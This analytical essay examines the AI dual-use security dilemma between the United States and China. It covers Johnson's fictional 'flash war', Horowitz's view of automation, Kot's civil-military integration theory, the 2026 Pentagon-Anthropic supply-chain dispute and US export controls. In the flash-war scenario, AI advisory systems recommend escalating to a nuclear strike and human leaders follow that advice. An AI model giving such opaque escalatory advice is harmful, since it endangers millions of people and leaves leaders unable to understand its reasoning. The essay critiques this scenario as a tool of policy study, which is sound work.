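Scholars disagree about whether democracies or autocracies would use AI more dangerously. According to Stratheia, Johnson's chapter considers how leaders' personalities and regime type affect the dilemma. Horowitz suggests that autocrats, who often distrust their own soldiers, may accept more risk to get an algorithm that will not join a coup or refuse an order to launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues instead that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to give launch decisions to anyone or anything else.

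Both arguments assume that autocrats want control. An autocrat could want a machine that obeys orders without question and still refuse one that decides what the orders should be, so the two views are easier to reconcile than they seem.

Regime type can also make a purely civilian product seem threatening. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that the chatbot's success made China anxious about losing the technological competition with the United States, and about its ideology and the regime's safety. The government responded with rules for generative AI to preserve stability at home. Better distinguishability would not have removed the fear for ideology and the regime, because that fear did not depend on suspecting a hidden military use.

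### The United States, China and shared command systems

Johnson describes Chinese and American strategists as overconfident about different things. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and its strategists tend to believe this pledge would keep a conventional war from becoming nuclear. They doubt that anyone could limit a nuclear war once it began. American strategists worry more that a conventional war could turn nuclear, but are more confident that they could control a nuclear war. Johnson concludes that these differences make a conventional war more likely to escalate.

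Johnson also uses "dual-use" for systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, although both uses are military. In a war over Taiwan, for example, American commanders might attack a Chinese command centre to stop conventional missiles. If the centre also controlled nuclear missiles, Chinese leaders could take the attack as the start of a nuclear first strike, because they would not know which forces the Americans were trying to disable.

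Doubt about whether AI is being put to civilian or military use can add to this problem. An army may use a company's supply-management AI software to plan its movements, and later to advise its leaders in a crisis. A rival that sees the software in use may not be able to tell whether it is watching a routine delivery, preparations for a conventional war or something worse. If the rival's leaders have only minutes to respond, they may have to act before they can rule out the worst explanation.

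Johnson's main remedy, set out in his 2022 article, is to keep nuclear weapons and their command systems separate from everything else, both physically and in military doctrine. A state could do much of this by itself, without learning what its rival's AI is for.

### The 2025 "flash war"

Johnson illustrates the argument with a fictional war between the United States and China, which opens the book and appears in his 2022 article. The war's name echoes the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe out about a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. In the story, rapid progress in commercial AI has persuaded both governments to use it for strategic advice. The United States fields an unfinished system only for non-lethal work, such as logistics and energy management. China fears falling behind and fields a similar system, which cannot authorise lethal force.

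| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat hits and sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel gathering intelligence in Taiwan's waters |
| 06:50 | Bots and deepfakes inflame the public reaction beyond what Beijing had planned for |
| 07:15 | Hackers enter American and Taiwanese military networks, China's automated logistics systems start up, and its nuclear missile launchers move |
| 07:20–07:25 | The American system reports a major threat and recommends a show of force; the White House sends a bomber over the strait |
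| 07:35–07:45 | The Chinese system notices more traffic between American commands, warns of an attack and advises striking first with conventional weapons |
| 07:50 | Chinese leaders authorise the strike |
| 07:55 | The American system recommends a limited nuclear strike |

Leaders in Washington accept the advice, and the nuclear exchange that follows kills millions before both sides stop. Afterwards, the designers cannot explain why the systems gave that advice, and nobody has kept adequate records. In the book's version, the American system correctly predicts that China will respond in kind and spare the American mainland, but following its advice is still disastrous.

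In Johnson's story, human leaders approve the major military steps and only take advice from AI. The story could therefore still happen even if AI Frontiers is right that no leader would put AI in charge of nuclear weapons. American forces already take advice from Maven, although suggesting targets is very different from warning a president that an attack is coming.

The story illustrates speed and misread military signals better than it illustrates low distinguishability. Doubt about whether AI is civilian or military matters mostly before the crisis, when governments adopt commercial AI. During the 85 minutes, each side reacts to missile launchers, bombers and military communications. Nobody mistakes a civilian activity for a military one, so clearer signs of civilian use would probably not have prevented the war.

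### What a scenario can show

Johnson defends his use of scenarios by pointing to the lack of data. Nobody knows how many nuclear accidents and near misses there have been, let alone how AI would have affected them. He cites the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who observed that if the Cuban missile crisis had ended in war, historians would have explained why war was inevitable. Imagining other outcomes helps check that habit. But Lebow's point applies to fiction too, because a novelist who has already chosen the ending can make each step towards it look natural.

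A scenario can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how likely it is. Six steps follow the collision in the table. If each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, all six would happen about 12% of the time, and if each had a 50% chance, less than 2% of the time. Johnson gives no such probabilities, and there is no good way to estimate them. A low probability for one sequence would not mean that war was unlikely, since there may be many other routes to it.

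Johnson (2025) revises his own flash war scenario in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, moving it to 2030 and extending it to 48 hours. The new version describes only Chinese and Taiwanese forces, yet it ends in a "limited nuclear exchange". Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so some other country must have joined in. Johnson does not say which one or why, though this is the most important step in the scenario.

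The pace of the flash war is also open to question. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders who planned to launch on warning of an attack might have only minutes to decide, but that leaders could have days or weeks in other cases. The flash war assumes that leaders have only minutes from the start, although a sunken drone would normally leave them days or weeks.

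Scenarios are still useful for finding weak points. Readers can look for moments when one more phone call or a separate nuclear command system would have stopped the war, and governments can rehearse those moments. Johnson also cites a Taiwan war game held by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which showed that escalation could quickly get out of control as each side crossed red lines that the other did not recognise. A war game is somewhat better evidence than a story because no single author controls both sides.

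### Does Johnson make too much of technology?

Kot criticizes writing on dual-use technology for focusing on technical features and neglecting the country that owns the technology. This criticism applies only partly to Johnson, who includes leaders, regimes and psychology in his account. He writes in his 2022 article that AI by itself is "unlikely to be a strategic game changer". Stratheia reports that he sees AI as a product of wider technological change, not as the origin of faster warfare or shared command systems.

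Johnson's use of the word "AI" is harder to defend. The reviewer in Arms Control Today notes that he uses it as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyberspace, space technology, GPS and 3D printing, but treats this as normal because other prominent writers do the same. Such broad usage makes it very hard to test the claim that AI is the leading aggravator. If satellites expose a country's missile launchers and AI only sorts the pictures faster, that country might be just as frightened without the AI. Both reviewers admire the book, and neither asks what evidence would count against its ranking of AI.

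### Horowitz on confidence in retaliation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, argues that AI's effect depends on how secure a nuclear state feels. He reasons that a state confident it can retaliate gains little from faster or more automatic nuclear systems, so it has no reason to accept their risks. A state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has more to gain. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted by automation than the United States.

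He also expects the danger to change over time. When a technology is new, people may trust it more than it deserves, and he thinks AI poses the greatest risk at this stage. After some disappointments, they may trust it too little and miss benefits such as faster detection of false alarms. With experience, their trust comes closer to what the technology can do.

There is as little evidence for this as for Johnson's account, and Horowitz says it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. His best example of a tempted state is Russia, which has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so it ought to be among the states more confident in their ability to retaliate. Horowitz explains its interest by noting that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which may make it rely on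 nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means confidence in retaliation is not the only factor that matters.

Johnson had already made much the same prediction in a 2020 article. He wrote that nuclear states with less confidence in their ability to retaliate will be more inclined to automate, and listed China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia. He and Horowitz differ more about how often states will feel insecure. Horowitz thinks most states will be careful, because armies want reliable weapons and leaders want to keep control of them. Johnson thinks competition will push states to use AI before it is ready.

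A state's confidence can also change in response to its rival. Suppose one country builds AI surveillance to protect itself, and another concludes that its own missile launchers are no longer safe. The second country may then automate its warning system or prepare to launch sooner, which gives the first a new reason to be afraid. Horowitz accepts that surveillance could have this effect if it worked well enough. The second country might believe the surveillance worked that well even if it didn't.

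Horowitz's argument also covers only part of the AI rivalry. A government confident that it can retaliate has a reason to keep AI out of its nuclear systems, but little reason to hold back on AI for conventional weapons or on commercial models. He acknowledges that AI in conventional warfare could still endanger nuclear stability, especially where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

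## How ties between state, firms and armed forces affect suspicion

Taiwan has long dominated the production of advanced chips, but this worries the United States less than China's technological rise over the past decade. Chips work the same way in both places, so Kot argues that a technology's features only partly explain how a rival reacts. The rival also considers who owns the technology and how easily the owner's government could turn it to military use.

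Kot judges dual-use distinguishability at the levels of technology, firm and country. For the technology, he adopts Hickey's factors, such as a model's inputs and use cases. A firm attracts suspicion if it often sells to the army or employs former officers as executives, or if the state can influence it through shares, subsidies or appointments. A firm can have military ties without state ties, or the reverse, since a private company may make only weapons and a state-owned one may make only consumer goods.

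Judging firms one at a time can fail because a company on a foreign blacklist can reopen under a new name, and officials need time to find out who is behind it. If they think this happens often, they may stop judging firms individually and treat the whole country as suspect.

### Two features of a country

Kot's first country-level factor is civil-military integration, the sharing of technology, people and production between civilian and defence industries. (This describes a country, whereas Vaynman and Volpe's "integration" describes a technology.) One indicator is a national strategy with a body to coordinate it. Another is "spin-on", when armed forces adopt commercial technology. A third is "spin-off", when military firms or inventions enter civilian markets, which counts because such firms may keep their ties to the military.

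Kot's other dimension is the subordination of firms to the state, meaning how far a government can make private companies serve its aims. He looks at how much the state plans the economy, who controls company boards, what the law obliges firms to do and how strongly officials can enforce those obligations. Private shareholders make most of the decisions in a liberal market economy, while owners and lenders with links to the government have much more say in what he calls a state-permeated economy.

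Both dimensions mostly measure how likely civilian technology is to reach the army, not how easily an outsider can tell whether it has. Kot classes China under Mao as indistinguishable because the state controlled the economy and devoted much of it to defence. But American officials in those years had little doubt that any resources China gained would eventually help its army.

In the railway example, ties between the state, firms and armed forces mainly raise the neighbour's starting suspicion. If it starts at 60% instead of 20%, even a clear civilian sign lowers it only to 14%, which is still above the 10% threshold, so the neighbour arms whichever sign it sees. The ties can also make the signs less informative. If most AI companies do some work for the army, an army contract is weak evidence of what any one of them mainly does.

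Taiwan is also a weak example for Kot's purpose. The United States has little reason to fear an attack from Taiwan, however closely Taiwanese firms work with their government. The contrast with China shows that it matters which country is involved, but Taiwan's friendly relations with the United States could explain that contrast without either of Kot's dimensions.

### Party cells, golden shares and private companies in China

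Under Mao, the state eliminated the private sector. From 1978, his successors loosened control, and by 2002 the Communist Party was admitting business owners as members. Many Western observers concluded that China was becoming an ordinary market economy. Kot recounts that when the former American president George H. W. Bush visited in 1998, the Chinese premier, Zhu Rongji, tried to explain to him that China was turning state enterprises into corporations without privatising them. Bush reportedly replied, "we know what's going on".

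Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has tightened the Communist Party's hold on companies. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist national intelligence work. In 2018, the government required all domestically listed companies to set up party cells. State bodies have also acquired "golden shares" in technology companies, small stakes that carry large powers. The internet regulator took 1% of Douyin, the main Chinese business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. This stake let it put an official on the board, who can reportedly veto decisions about content.

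The Chinese government also invests heavily in AI companies. Among Chinese AI firms that have received both state and private venture capital, 71% got the state money first. State funding is therefore a poor way to identify dangerous firms, since so many successful ones have received it.

These ties do not prove that private companies work for the army. Some scholars think the party has changed what private firms say more than what they do. Kot answers that the appearance of party influence is enough to make foreign governments suspicious. He is probably right, but this doesn't establish how suspicious they should be. State ownership is also a crude guide. Taiwan's government helped found TSMC, the island's leading chipmaker, and still owns about 6% of it, a far larger stake than the Chinese regulator has in Douyin.

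### How far military-civil fusion has worked

Military-civil fusion, China's national strategy for civil-military integration, grew out of decades of earlier policy. In the 1980s, Deng Xiaoping had defence factories start making civilian goods, and by the end of the 1990s these made up over 80% of the defence sector's output. Some of these companies looked commercial to foreigners but still supplied the army. In 2005, a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, formed a joint venture with Harris, an American defence contractor.

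Later reforms allowed private companies in China to compete for military contracts from 2005, and in 2015 the army opened a website to advertise what it wanted to buy. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2016 and set up a central commission to run it in 2017.

The results are hard to measure. According to official Chinese figures that Kot cites, fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. Private companies seem more involved in AI. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020 and found that private technology companies made up 61% of the suppliers they could identify.

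These figures are compatible because even if few private companies work for the army, they can still make up most of its AI suppliers. Two-thirds of the private suppliers had opened since 2010, and most were small. So the contracts show that the army buys AI from start-ups, but they don't show that China's best-known AI companies are among its main suppliers. The data also include only the contracts the army chose to publish.

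American assessments are more confident. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) finds that fusion has made "rapid progress" in military AI by drawing on commercial advances. The commission, which advises Congress, inferred the army's aims partly from its purchases, which are weaker evidence of how well the resulting weapons work. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, goes further and credits fusion with giving the army capabilities that could provide an advantage in a war.

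Since the late 2010s, Chinese officials have been replacing the fusion label with a broader plan to combine civilian and military resources. Tai Ming Cheung, a scholar of China's defence industry, calls the policy "opaque and still in its infancy" in *Back to the Future* (2025). Buying software from start-ups may be going well even if the plan to reorganise the whole economy has barely begun. A rival that cannot tell which parts of the policy are working may assume that all of them are.

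### The United States by the same measures

Kot applies his indicators in detail only to China, but they also fit much of what the United States does.

| Indicator | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy and coordinating body | Military-civil fusion, with a central commission since 2017 | No single equivalent, but bodies such as the Defense Innovation Unit bring commercial technology into the armed forces |
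| Spin-on | Private companies were 61% of known suppliers in the 2020 AI contracts | The armed forces have used Claude since 2024 |
| Spin-off | Defence factories moved into civilian goods from the 1980s | The internet and GPS began as military projects |
| State role in companies | Party cells and golden shares | Mostly private owners, but since 2025 the government has held about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a golden share in US Steel |
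| Legal power over companies | Firms must assist intelligence work and have little recourse in court | The government can exclude a supplier as a security risk, and the supplier can sue |

In a 2022 book that Kot cites, Cheung found that the American system for turning technology into military power was larger and more mature than China's, and that it mixed public and private institutions more deeply. The American system developed gradually from the Second World War onwards, when the armed forces recruited scientists from universities and industry. China had to build its version quickly, through state campaigns with names and slogans, so foreigners may notice it more easily.

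American AI companies have moved closer to the armed forces. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract that July.

If civil-military integration drives suspicion, China should have become more wary of American AI as American companies went from refusing defence work to seeking it. Kot does not test this, because he thinks China's distrust of the United States has been fairly constant, which leaves little change to explain. But if distrust did stay constant during that shift, that would count against his theory.

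### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Kot's second dimension is about whether a government can make companies serve its aims. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought publicly over this question in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on the 26th.

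The government's response went beyond cancelling a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. On 6 March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

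The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026) and had no sound reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

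On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Neomi Rao, one of the two judges in the majority, had called the model "a fundamental black box" at an earlier hearing. The law covers suppliers who "manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority held that the supplier's motive did not matter.

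Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar objection on behalf of technology companies, which want to keep control over how customers use their products.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the appeals case, makes the opposing argument that a supplier should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". This has some force as an argument about democratic accountability for war, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. To a foreign rival, however, it means that American companies should not be able to limit how the armed forces use the technology they supply.

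On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Until it acts, both rulings stand, so one designation is unlawful and the other remains in force.

### What a rival could learn from the dispute

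The dispute shows that an American company can refuse the Pentagon's terms, sue the government and win at least one case. By contrast, Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, disappeared from public view after regulators stopped the stock market launch of its sister company, Ant Group, in 2020. This is a real difference between the two countries on Kot's second dimension, and foreigners can confirm much of it by reading American court records.

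The refusal was expensive, though, and other companies will have noticed. The appeals court's ruling makes it riskier for them to insist on their own limits. If they drop those limits, American firms will become more subordinate to the state, even without a law ordering them to cooperate.

The dispute is also a narrow test, because Anthropic rejected only two uses and accepted most other military work. One of its limits barred surveillance only of Americans, so it did not protect people in China or Iran. Since Anthropic could not see what Claude did on military networks, a rival had little reason to rely on the limits.

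Anthropic's refusal also did not keep the technology from the armed forces, which could turn to other suppliers. A rival worried about American military AI as a whole would therefore learn little from one company's principles, though a rival trying to judge only Anthropic might learn more. If the Pentagon removes Claude from its systems, Anthropic's products will become easier to recognise as civilian, but only because the government punished the company for trying to limit their military use.

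### Who names the threat

Chatbots and phone networks are less obviously dangerous than tanks, so someone has to persuade people that they are a threat. *The dual-use security dilemma and the social construction of insecurity* (Lupovici, 2021) argues that the people who name a dual-use threat help to create it. They describe a rival's technology as a danger to win support for measures against it. Scholars call this "securitization", which means presenting something as a threat so grave that it justifies extraordinary measures. The rival's response to those measures then creates more insecurity.

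Kot accepts that threats are partly a matter of what people say about them, but he asks when it makes sense to call something a threat. He thinks Lupovici's approach needs to explain how material conditions affect what people call a threat. For example, an American who calls the Chinese telecoms company Huawei a military risk can defend that warning more easily because the company's founder served in the Chinese army's engineering corps and the company supplies the army.

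Yet Kot also describes distinguishability as "not a material fact but an interpretation", and his evidence shows how much interpretations can change. In 1998, Bush saw more separation between Chinese companies and the state than Zhu was claiming. Antony Blinken, a later secretary of state, said that China had "really no distinction between private companies and the state", which goes too far the other way. Conditions in China changed between the two remarks, but American opinion seems to have changed more.

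As hostility grows, facts about a product also have less influence on whether governments call it civilian or military. In 1909, the Declaration of London sorted wartime cargo into goods used only for war, goods with both military and peaceful uses, and goods unlikely to be used in war. Although the goods had not become any harder to tell apart, governments abandoned these distinctions when the world wars broke out because they came to believe that anything an enemy imported would free up resources for its army.

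### The limits of studying one country

Kot studied how the United States saw China, mostly through English-language sources. He drew his indicators of civil-military integration partly from the Chinese case, so China would be expected to fit them. He acknowledges that findings from a single case may not apply elsewhere and can exaggerate the contrast between a free-market America and a state-run China.

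Under Xi, the party tightened its control over companies and the army drew more on private suppliers while relations with the United States were getting worse. Because these changes happened together, China's history alone cannot show which of them made Americans more suspicious. Hostility may even have come first and led Americans to pay attention to company ties they had previously overlooked.

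Israel would make a useful comparison because it has friendly relations with the United States and many founders of its technology companies served in military intelligence. If American officials are not alarmed by Israeli AI, then close ties between companies and the military are not enough to cause alarm. Those ties could still matter between rivals. Testing this would require a second technological rival of the United States whose companies had few ties to its military, and there is no obvious candidate.

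## Export controls and the US–China cycle of reaction

Kot's main evidence comes from American export controls on China, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods there. He used process tracing, in which a researcher follows one case step by step and checks whether each step happened for the reasons the theory gives. If he is right, American controls should have tightened as Chinese companies became harder to separate from their government and military.

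In the 1980s, the United States wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union, and it sold the Chinese army torpedoes, artillery-locating radar and equipment for making shells. Since US officials were already helping the army, they had little reason to ask whether a computer sold to China would end up in a bank or a missile programme.

### Separate rules for civilian and military buyers

The military relationship collapsed after June 1989, when Chinese troops crushed protests in Beijing and the United States and its European allies stopped selling China arms. The Soviet Union, the common enemy of the United States and China, then broke up, and a crisis over Taiwan in 1995–96 made relations worse. Yet the United States loosened its controls on dual-use goods in these years. The body that had coordinated Western countries' controls dissolved in 1994, and its replacement was voluntary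 and had no agreed targets. European governments saw China mostly as a market, so European companies would sell computers there if American companies refused to.

The United States settled on end-use controls, which allow a sale for civilian purposes and refuse it for military ones. Under a 1996 rule, a Chinese civilian buyer could import a computer rated at up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, while the limit for a military buyer was 2,000 million. The Commerce Department confirmed the policy in its 2007 "China Rule", which required sellers to get a licence for 20 sensitive kinds of product if they knew or suspected that the Chinese army would use them. The rule also let some trusted Chinese companies import without licences. In 2020, an estimated $22.6 billion of American exports to China were dual-use goods under export controls, and 97.9% of them were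 shipped without a licence.

Kot argues that this policy seemed workable because Chinese companies appeared to be growing more independent of the state. Relations were getting worse while the controls loosened, which supports his case because hostility alone cannot explain the change. But officials might also have loosened the controls without believing in the distinction, because China could buy the same machines elsewhere. Some officials did not much trust the distinction. A former Pentagon official recalled a "strong feeling" in the government of the mid-1990s that China, cut off from Western arms, would turn to dual-use goods instead.

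### When nobody can check the end use

An end-use control works only if someone can find out what happens to the goods after the sale. An exporter knows the buyer's name and what the buyer says the goods are for, but the buyer can resell them or use them for its own military contracts. In testimony to Congress, the former Pentagon official Steve Coonen (2023) cited a Washington Post investigation that found American software had helped China take the lead in hypersonic weapons. He called this an "utter failure" of the controls.

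An extension of the railway example shows what a government might do about this. Suppose that 20 of every 100 Chinese buyers would pass an American chip to the army. Each civilian sale is worth 1 unit to the United States. Each diverted chip costs it either 10 units or 3, depending on how dangerous the chip is. The government can sell to everyone, sell to nobody, or refuse only the buyers who show a military-looking sign:

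| Policy | Result if a diverted chip costs 10 | Result if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone | 80 − 200 = −120 | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Screen buyers, with clear signs (90% and 10%) | 72 − 20 = 52 | 72 − 6 = 66 |
| Screen buyers, with blurred signs (55% and 45%) | 44 − 90 = −46 | 44 − 27 = 17 |
| Sell to nobody | 0 | 0 |

When signs are clear, screening is the best policy in both columns. When they are blurred, the government does better to ban sales to the whole country if diversion is very harmful, and to sell to everyone if it is not. Low distinguishability therefore makes screening useless, but whether it leads to a ban depends on how dangerous the government thinks diversion is. This would explain why doubts about Chinese buyers led to few restrictions in the 1990s and to sweeping ones once officials thought that advanced chips could transform an army.

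The ban also cuts off the 80 civilian buyers, who have done nothing wrong. Their government is unlikely to see it as a precaution.

### The growth of the Entity List

The United States tried to identify dangerous buyers before it banned sales to a whole country. In 1997, the Commerce Department created the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. At first, the list covered organisations that helped programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Since 2007, it has also covered those that act against American security interests in other ways, such as by helping to modernise China's armed forces.

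The best-known listing, of Huawei in May 2019, fits the theory only loosely. In a speech published by the USC US-China Institute (2019), the State Department official Christopher Ford said his bureau had nominated Huawei after the Justice Department indicted the company that January. The official reason for the listing was mainly that Huawei had broken American sanctions on Iran. Kot adds that Washington also wanted concessions in trade talks. But there were already doubts about the company's loyalties in 2012, when a House committee complained that Huawei would not clearly explain its relations with the Chinese government and army.

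To see whether such doubts drove the rest of the list, Kot downloaded it and wrote a program to collect the government's published reason for each entry. He had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, categorize each reason and rate its confidence, then repeated this with a different prompt. Where the two answers differed or confidence was low, he chose the category himself.

| Reason for listing a Chinese organisation | May 2019 | March 2025 |
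|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Passing goods to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Passing goods to other destinations | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 |
| Total | 182 | 1,059 |

By April 2025, China had 1,065 entries, almost as many as Russia, which was at war. Military use accounts for 66% of the growth since 2019. The official reasons for at least 471 Chinese entries include "military modernization", and those for 175 include "military-civil fusion".

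These numbers show that American officials often cited military use, as Kot's theory predicts. They are weaker evidence that this reason had become more important, because its share of the Chinese entries fell from 73% in 2019 to 67% in 2025. The United States was listing far more Chinese organisations for every reason, which could simply mean that it had become more hostile to China or more willing to use the list. Kot also used the 2025 list, so his totals for earlier years omit organisations that had since been removed, which probably makes the growth look somewhat steeper than it was.

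The AI industry shows the same mixture. Kot examined 19 major Chinese technology companies and laboratories, of which 14 were on the Entity List. Six were listed for helping to modernise the army and six for human rights abuses, mostly for helping the government watch people in Xinjiang. The other two were Huawei and its chip designer. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and ByteDance, which make some of China's leading language models, were not on the list.

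Published reasons are not always the real ones, and the government may be unable to publish its best evidence. The Pentagon removed the smartphone maker Xiaomi from its separate list of Chinese military companies after Xiaomi sued. When it also dropped Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, some analysts suspected that it wanted to avoid revealing classified intelligence in court. If they were right, the disclosure problem affected the accuser as well as the accused.

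### October 2022: from buyers to a country

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips, and the equipment to make them, to anywhere in China. The rule extended controls that had covered chips designed or modified for weapons to ordinary commercial products. The department justified this by saying that the Chinese army used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that advanced chips could speed up the army's decisions and improve its autonomous weapons.

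This step fits the mechanism best. American officials had found that listing companies one at a time did not keep technology from the Chinese army, so they stopped trying to tell the companies apart. The ban was also expensive. American chip companies earn 30–40% of their revenue from Chinese customers, according to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*. In the table's terms, Washington gave up a lot of civilian trade, so it must have thought diversion was very harmful or valued something else the ban would achieve.

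The export control experts Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, whom Kot quotes, write that the US government had come to see China's ability to make advanced chips as a risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". If so, even perfect inspections would not have satisfied the government, because a factory that makes only civilian chips today could supply the army next year. That is a fear about how quickly civilian production can be converted to military use, but a government that mainly wanted to stay ahead would give the same reason.

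The United States expanded its controls in October 2023, in an update that cited military-civil fusion by name, and again on 2 December 2024. In December it added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data quickly to AI chips (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). It also extended a rule that applies American controls to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

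### Is an export control defensive?

American officials insisted that they did not want to hold back China's economy. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said in 2023 that the controls were not meant to stifle Chinese modernisation. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, told exporters in a presentation that it was not trying "to impede China's economic development or to favor U.S. companies" (BIS, 2024). Many observers, including some Americans, did not believe this. One analyst wrote that Washington meant to "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer".

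Kot describes this second ambiguity in terms of geoeconomic distinguishability, or how easily a state can tell a legitimate economic measure from a predatory one. The problem resembles Jervis's problem of telling defensive weapons from offensive ones. An export control that keeps a country's technology out of a rival's weapons also denies the rival's factories technology they need. Subsidies can be just as ambiguous. When China builds many plants for older kinds of chip, it may be meeting demand at home or planning to flood foreign markets and ruin its competitors.

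US export controls do commercial damage, whatever Washington intends. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared foreign companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted companies and found that being listed significantly reduced a company's revenue, employment and assets.

American doubt about what Chinese buyers were doing led to a policy that gave China new reason to doubt American motives. As long as the United States sold computers freely to Chinese banks but refused them to the army, China had some evidence that American aims were limited, because a government that wanted to cripple the Chinese economy would have refused the banks as well. The controls on advanced chips introduced in October 2022 gave China little such evidence, because a government that feared China's military and one that wanted to cripple its economy would have written much the same rule.

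Darren Lim and Victor Ferguson described this kind of spiral before the chip ban, in *Conscious Decoupling*, their 2019 chapter for a yearbook on China. They call it a "technology security dilemma", in which each side feels threatened by steps that the other considers necessary for its own safety. In their first example, China imported about 90% of the chips it needed, so it subsidised its own industry, bought foreign companies and allegedly stole designs. The United States blocked purchases and briefly banned sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. China then redoubled its efforts to make its own chips, which alarmed Washington again.

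The second example involves the large technology companies that the Chinese government supports. Foreign governments fear that China could use a company such as Huawei to spy, so they shut it out of their markets. The Chinese government responds with more support, which makes the company more dependent on the state and harder to tell apart from it. American restrictions thus made the original problem worse by giving China a reason to bring its companies closer to the state.

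Elsa Kania and Adam Segal proposed a similar idea, the "techno-security dilemma", in a chapter of deLisle and Goldstein's *After Engagement* (2021). In Kot's summary, one country's efforts to promote innovation provoke new efforts in the other. A research programme can start this spiral even without export controls.

Neither idea depends entirely on doubt about whether a technology's use is civilian or military. Lim and Ferguson say that the United States feared the military uses of Chinese chips and also feared losing its lead, which would worry it even if every Chinese chip had a civilian use. Xi Jinping feared that China would be cut off. In 2016, two years before the ZTE ban, he called foreign control of core technology "our greatest hidden danger". He would have had that worry even if he had known exactly what American companies did for the Pentagon.

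The same chapter ends with some hope that separation could calm both sides, because a China with its own supply chain would have less to fear from American controls. So far, the separation has caused disputes and is too incomplete to end them.

### China's countermeasures

For years, China responded mostly by strengthening its own industry, because it had little besides minerals that American AI companies could not do without. In 2023, it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers use. In December 2024, the day after the United States listed the 140 companies, China's commerce ministry announced two sets of tougher restrictions (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). One banned all exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. The other banned, in principle,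 dual-use exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to anyone in the United States, and tightened checks on the end use of graphite.

China put both an end-use control and a country-wide ban in the same notice. It has the same practical problem as the United States, since it cannot easily find out whether gallium sold to an American factory will end up in a phone charger or a radar. But the timing suggests that China was mainly retaliating.

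Later steps fit the mechanism even less. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China barred dual-use exports to 16 American organisations in April 2025. President Trump had just announced steep new tariffs, so the dispute was about trade in general. In September 2025, the United States published a rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. This step does fit, because it would stop a listed company from buying through a subsidiary. Within two weeks, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics.

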